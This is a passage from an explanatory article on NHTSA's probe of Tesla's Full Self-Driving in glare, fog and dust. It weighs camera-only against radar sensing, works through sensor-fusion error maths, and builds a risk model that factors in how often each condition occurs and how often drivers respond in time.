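Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a crash rate would also require the distance that cars travelled with FSD on in glare, fog and dust. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model but not by weather, so those figures alone would not show whether FSD crashes more often in fog than a human driver does.

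The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, which doesn't imply that Tesla hid crashes.

NHTSA counts any crash in reduced visibility as relevant if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. At 108 km/h, a car covers 450 metres in 15 seconds. This fairly broad definition rightly includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment, but it could also include some in which the driver had been in control for several seconds.

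Tesla's overall safety figures don't show how well its software drives in glare, dust or fog. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving release in the EU gets delayed* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD in Europe were 4.1 times less likely to crash than manually driven ones, over 100 million kilometres. The figures are unaudited, and a good average can hide poor performance in fog. As a hypothetical example, suppose manually driven cars have 4 crashes per million kilometres in all conditions, while cars using FSD have 0.9 in clear weather and 8 in fog. If 1% of the distance is in fog, cars using FSD average 0.97 crashes per million kilometres (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 8). They would then be about 4.1 times less likely to crash overall, but twice as likely to crash in fog.

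### The July letter and Tesla's replies

One of the 24 requests in the July letter concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given to NHTSA. NHTSA calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving, and asks for the related messages, test records and reports. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the document's title that it almost certainly analyzes situations in which radar detects things that cameras miss.

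NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video about FSD's reported struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has not ruled on whether these statements misled drivers.

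Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to respond. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. The other 16 answers remained due in August.

Even if Tesla answers fully, the public may not see the answers. After an earlier reply, NHTSA recorded in its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) that Tesla had requested confidentiality for the whole response, so no public version was available. Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on eight in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). These incidents should not be added to the nine, because a request for data doesn't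 establish that poor visibility played a part. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Musk gives two main reasons for using only cameras. He argues that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. He also argues that ordinary radar adds more error than useful information once the camera system is good enough. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that pure vision would be safer than vision with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision.

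Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, and reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Jalopnik argues that a car should use any technology that perceives the road better than people can, and that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. The claim about visibility is more convincing for radar than for lidar, because lidar measures distance with laser light, which fog and dust also scatter. According to *Tesla-Aktie trotzdem stark* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX on finanzen.at, the robotaxi company Waymo and other developers use lidar, and experts and competitors criticise Tesla's cheaper approach as not safe enough.

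Whether a second sensor helps depends partly on how the software combines the two. Suppose both estimate the distance to a car ahead, with independent errors that average zero. If the camera estimate gets the weight w and the radar estimate the rest, the typical error of the combined estimate is:

σ = √(w² · σ_camera² + (1 − w)² · σ_radar²)

If a camera had a hypothetical error of 1 metre and a radar had one of 3 metres, weighting them equally would give a combined error of 1.6 metres. Adding radar would then make the estimate worse, as Musk argues. Putting 90% of the weight on the camera would reduce the error to 0.95 metres, slightly better than the camera alone.

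If fog then increases the camera's error to 10 metres, keeping the same weights gives a combined error of 9 metres. Shifting about 92% of the weight to the radar lowers it to 2.9 metres, but the software must first detect that the camera has become unreliable. A car with radar therefore still needs the function that NHTSA is investigating. The example also understates radar's errors, because a false echo can make the software detect an obstacle that isn't there, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of error.

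Radar would be most likely to help when FSD loses track of a vehicle ahead, because metal reflects radio waves strongly. It is less certain that radar would have helped in the fatal crash, because a pedestrian reflects much less. NHTSA has asked how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Dividing the distance in fog by the distance in clear conditions would give a retention score for the actual driving system, though it would not show whether the driver gets a warning.

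### From a corruption score to risk on the road

A corruption benchmark usually gives every corruption and severity equal weight. The risk to a car also depends on how often each condition occurs and whether anyone notices the problem in time. For one trip, it can be written as:

risk = Σ p(c, s) · f(c, s) · (1 − d(c, s))

Here p is how often corruption c occurs at severity s, f is how often it then causes a dangerous error, and d is how often the system or driver notices and responds in time. The result is the expected number of dangerous errors per trip that nobody catches. All the numbers in this example are invented:

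| | Mild glare | Dense dust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips affected, p | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a dangerous error, f | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance of a response in time, d | 90% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors per million trips | 2 | 30 |

Dense dust is 200 times rarer than mild glare but accounts for 15 times as many dangerous errors. Halving the errors in mild glare would lower the total from 32 per million trips to 31, while halving those in dense dust would lower it to 17. A benchmark that weighted the two conditions equally would not show which improvement mattered more.

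The more dangerous system can even get the better score. Suppose a second system makes a fifth fewer dangerous errors in both conditions, but only half of its errors in glare and a tenth of those in dust get a response in time. It would have 8 uncaught errors in glare and 36 in dust, 44 in total, but would still rank first on a test that counted only errors.

The chance of a response in time depends on both the software and the driver:

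d = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

In this formula, a is the chance of a timely alert, r₁ is the chance that the driver responds in time after an alert, and r₀ is the chance that the driver responds in time without one. The 40% for dense dust could come from a = 50%, r₁ = 70% and r₀ = 10%. If the system always gave a timely alert, d would rise to 70% and the risk from dust would halve, even if the software detected obstacles no better. If a quieter alert lowered r₁ to 50%, d would fall to 30% and the uncaught errors in dust would rise from 30 to 35.

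The driver's attention therefore also matters. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how people become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving well. It also reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played a part, so the crash doesn't belong with the nine.

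Software updates can change several parts of the formula at once. Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early users in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and better control of speed in bad weather, which could lower f. The release notes also mention less strict attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which could lower r₀. The claimed 25-fold improvement doesn't show the net effect of these changes in fog or glare.

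The counts of correct and missed detections that NHTSA requested would help to estimate a for FSD, and the Tesla studies of driver reaction times that it requested could inform r₁ and r₀. Estimating p would require records of how often cars using FSD encounter glare, fog and dust at each severity, which the mileage figures in the July request would not provide.
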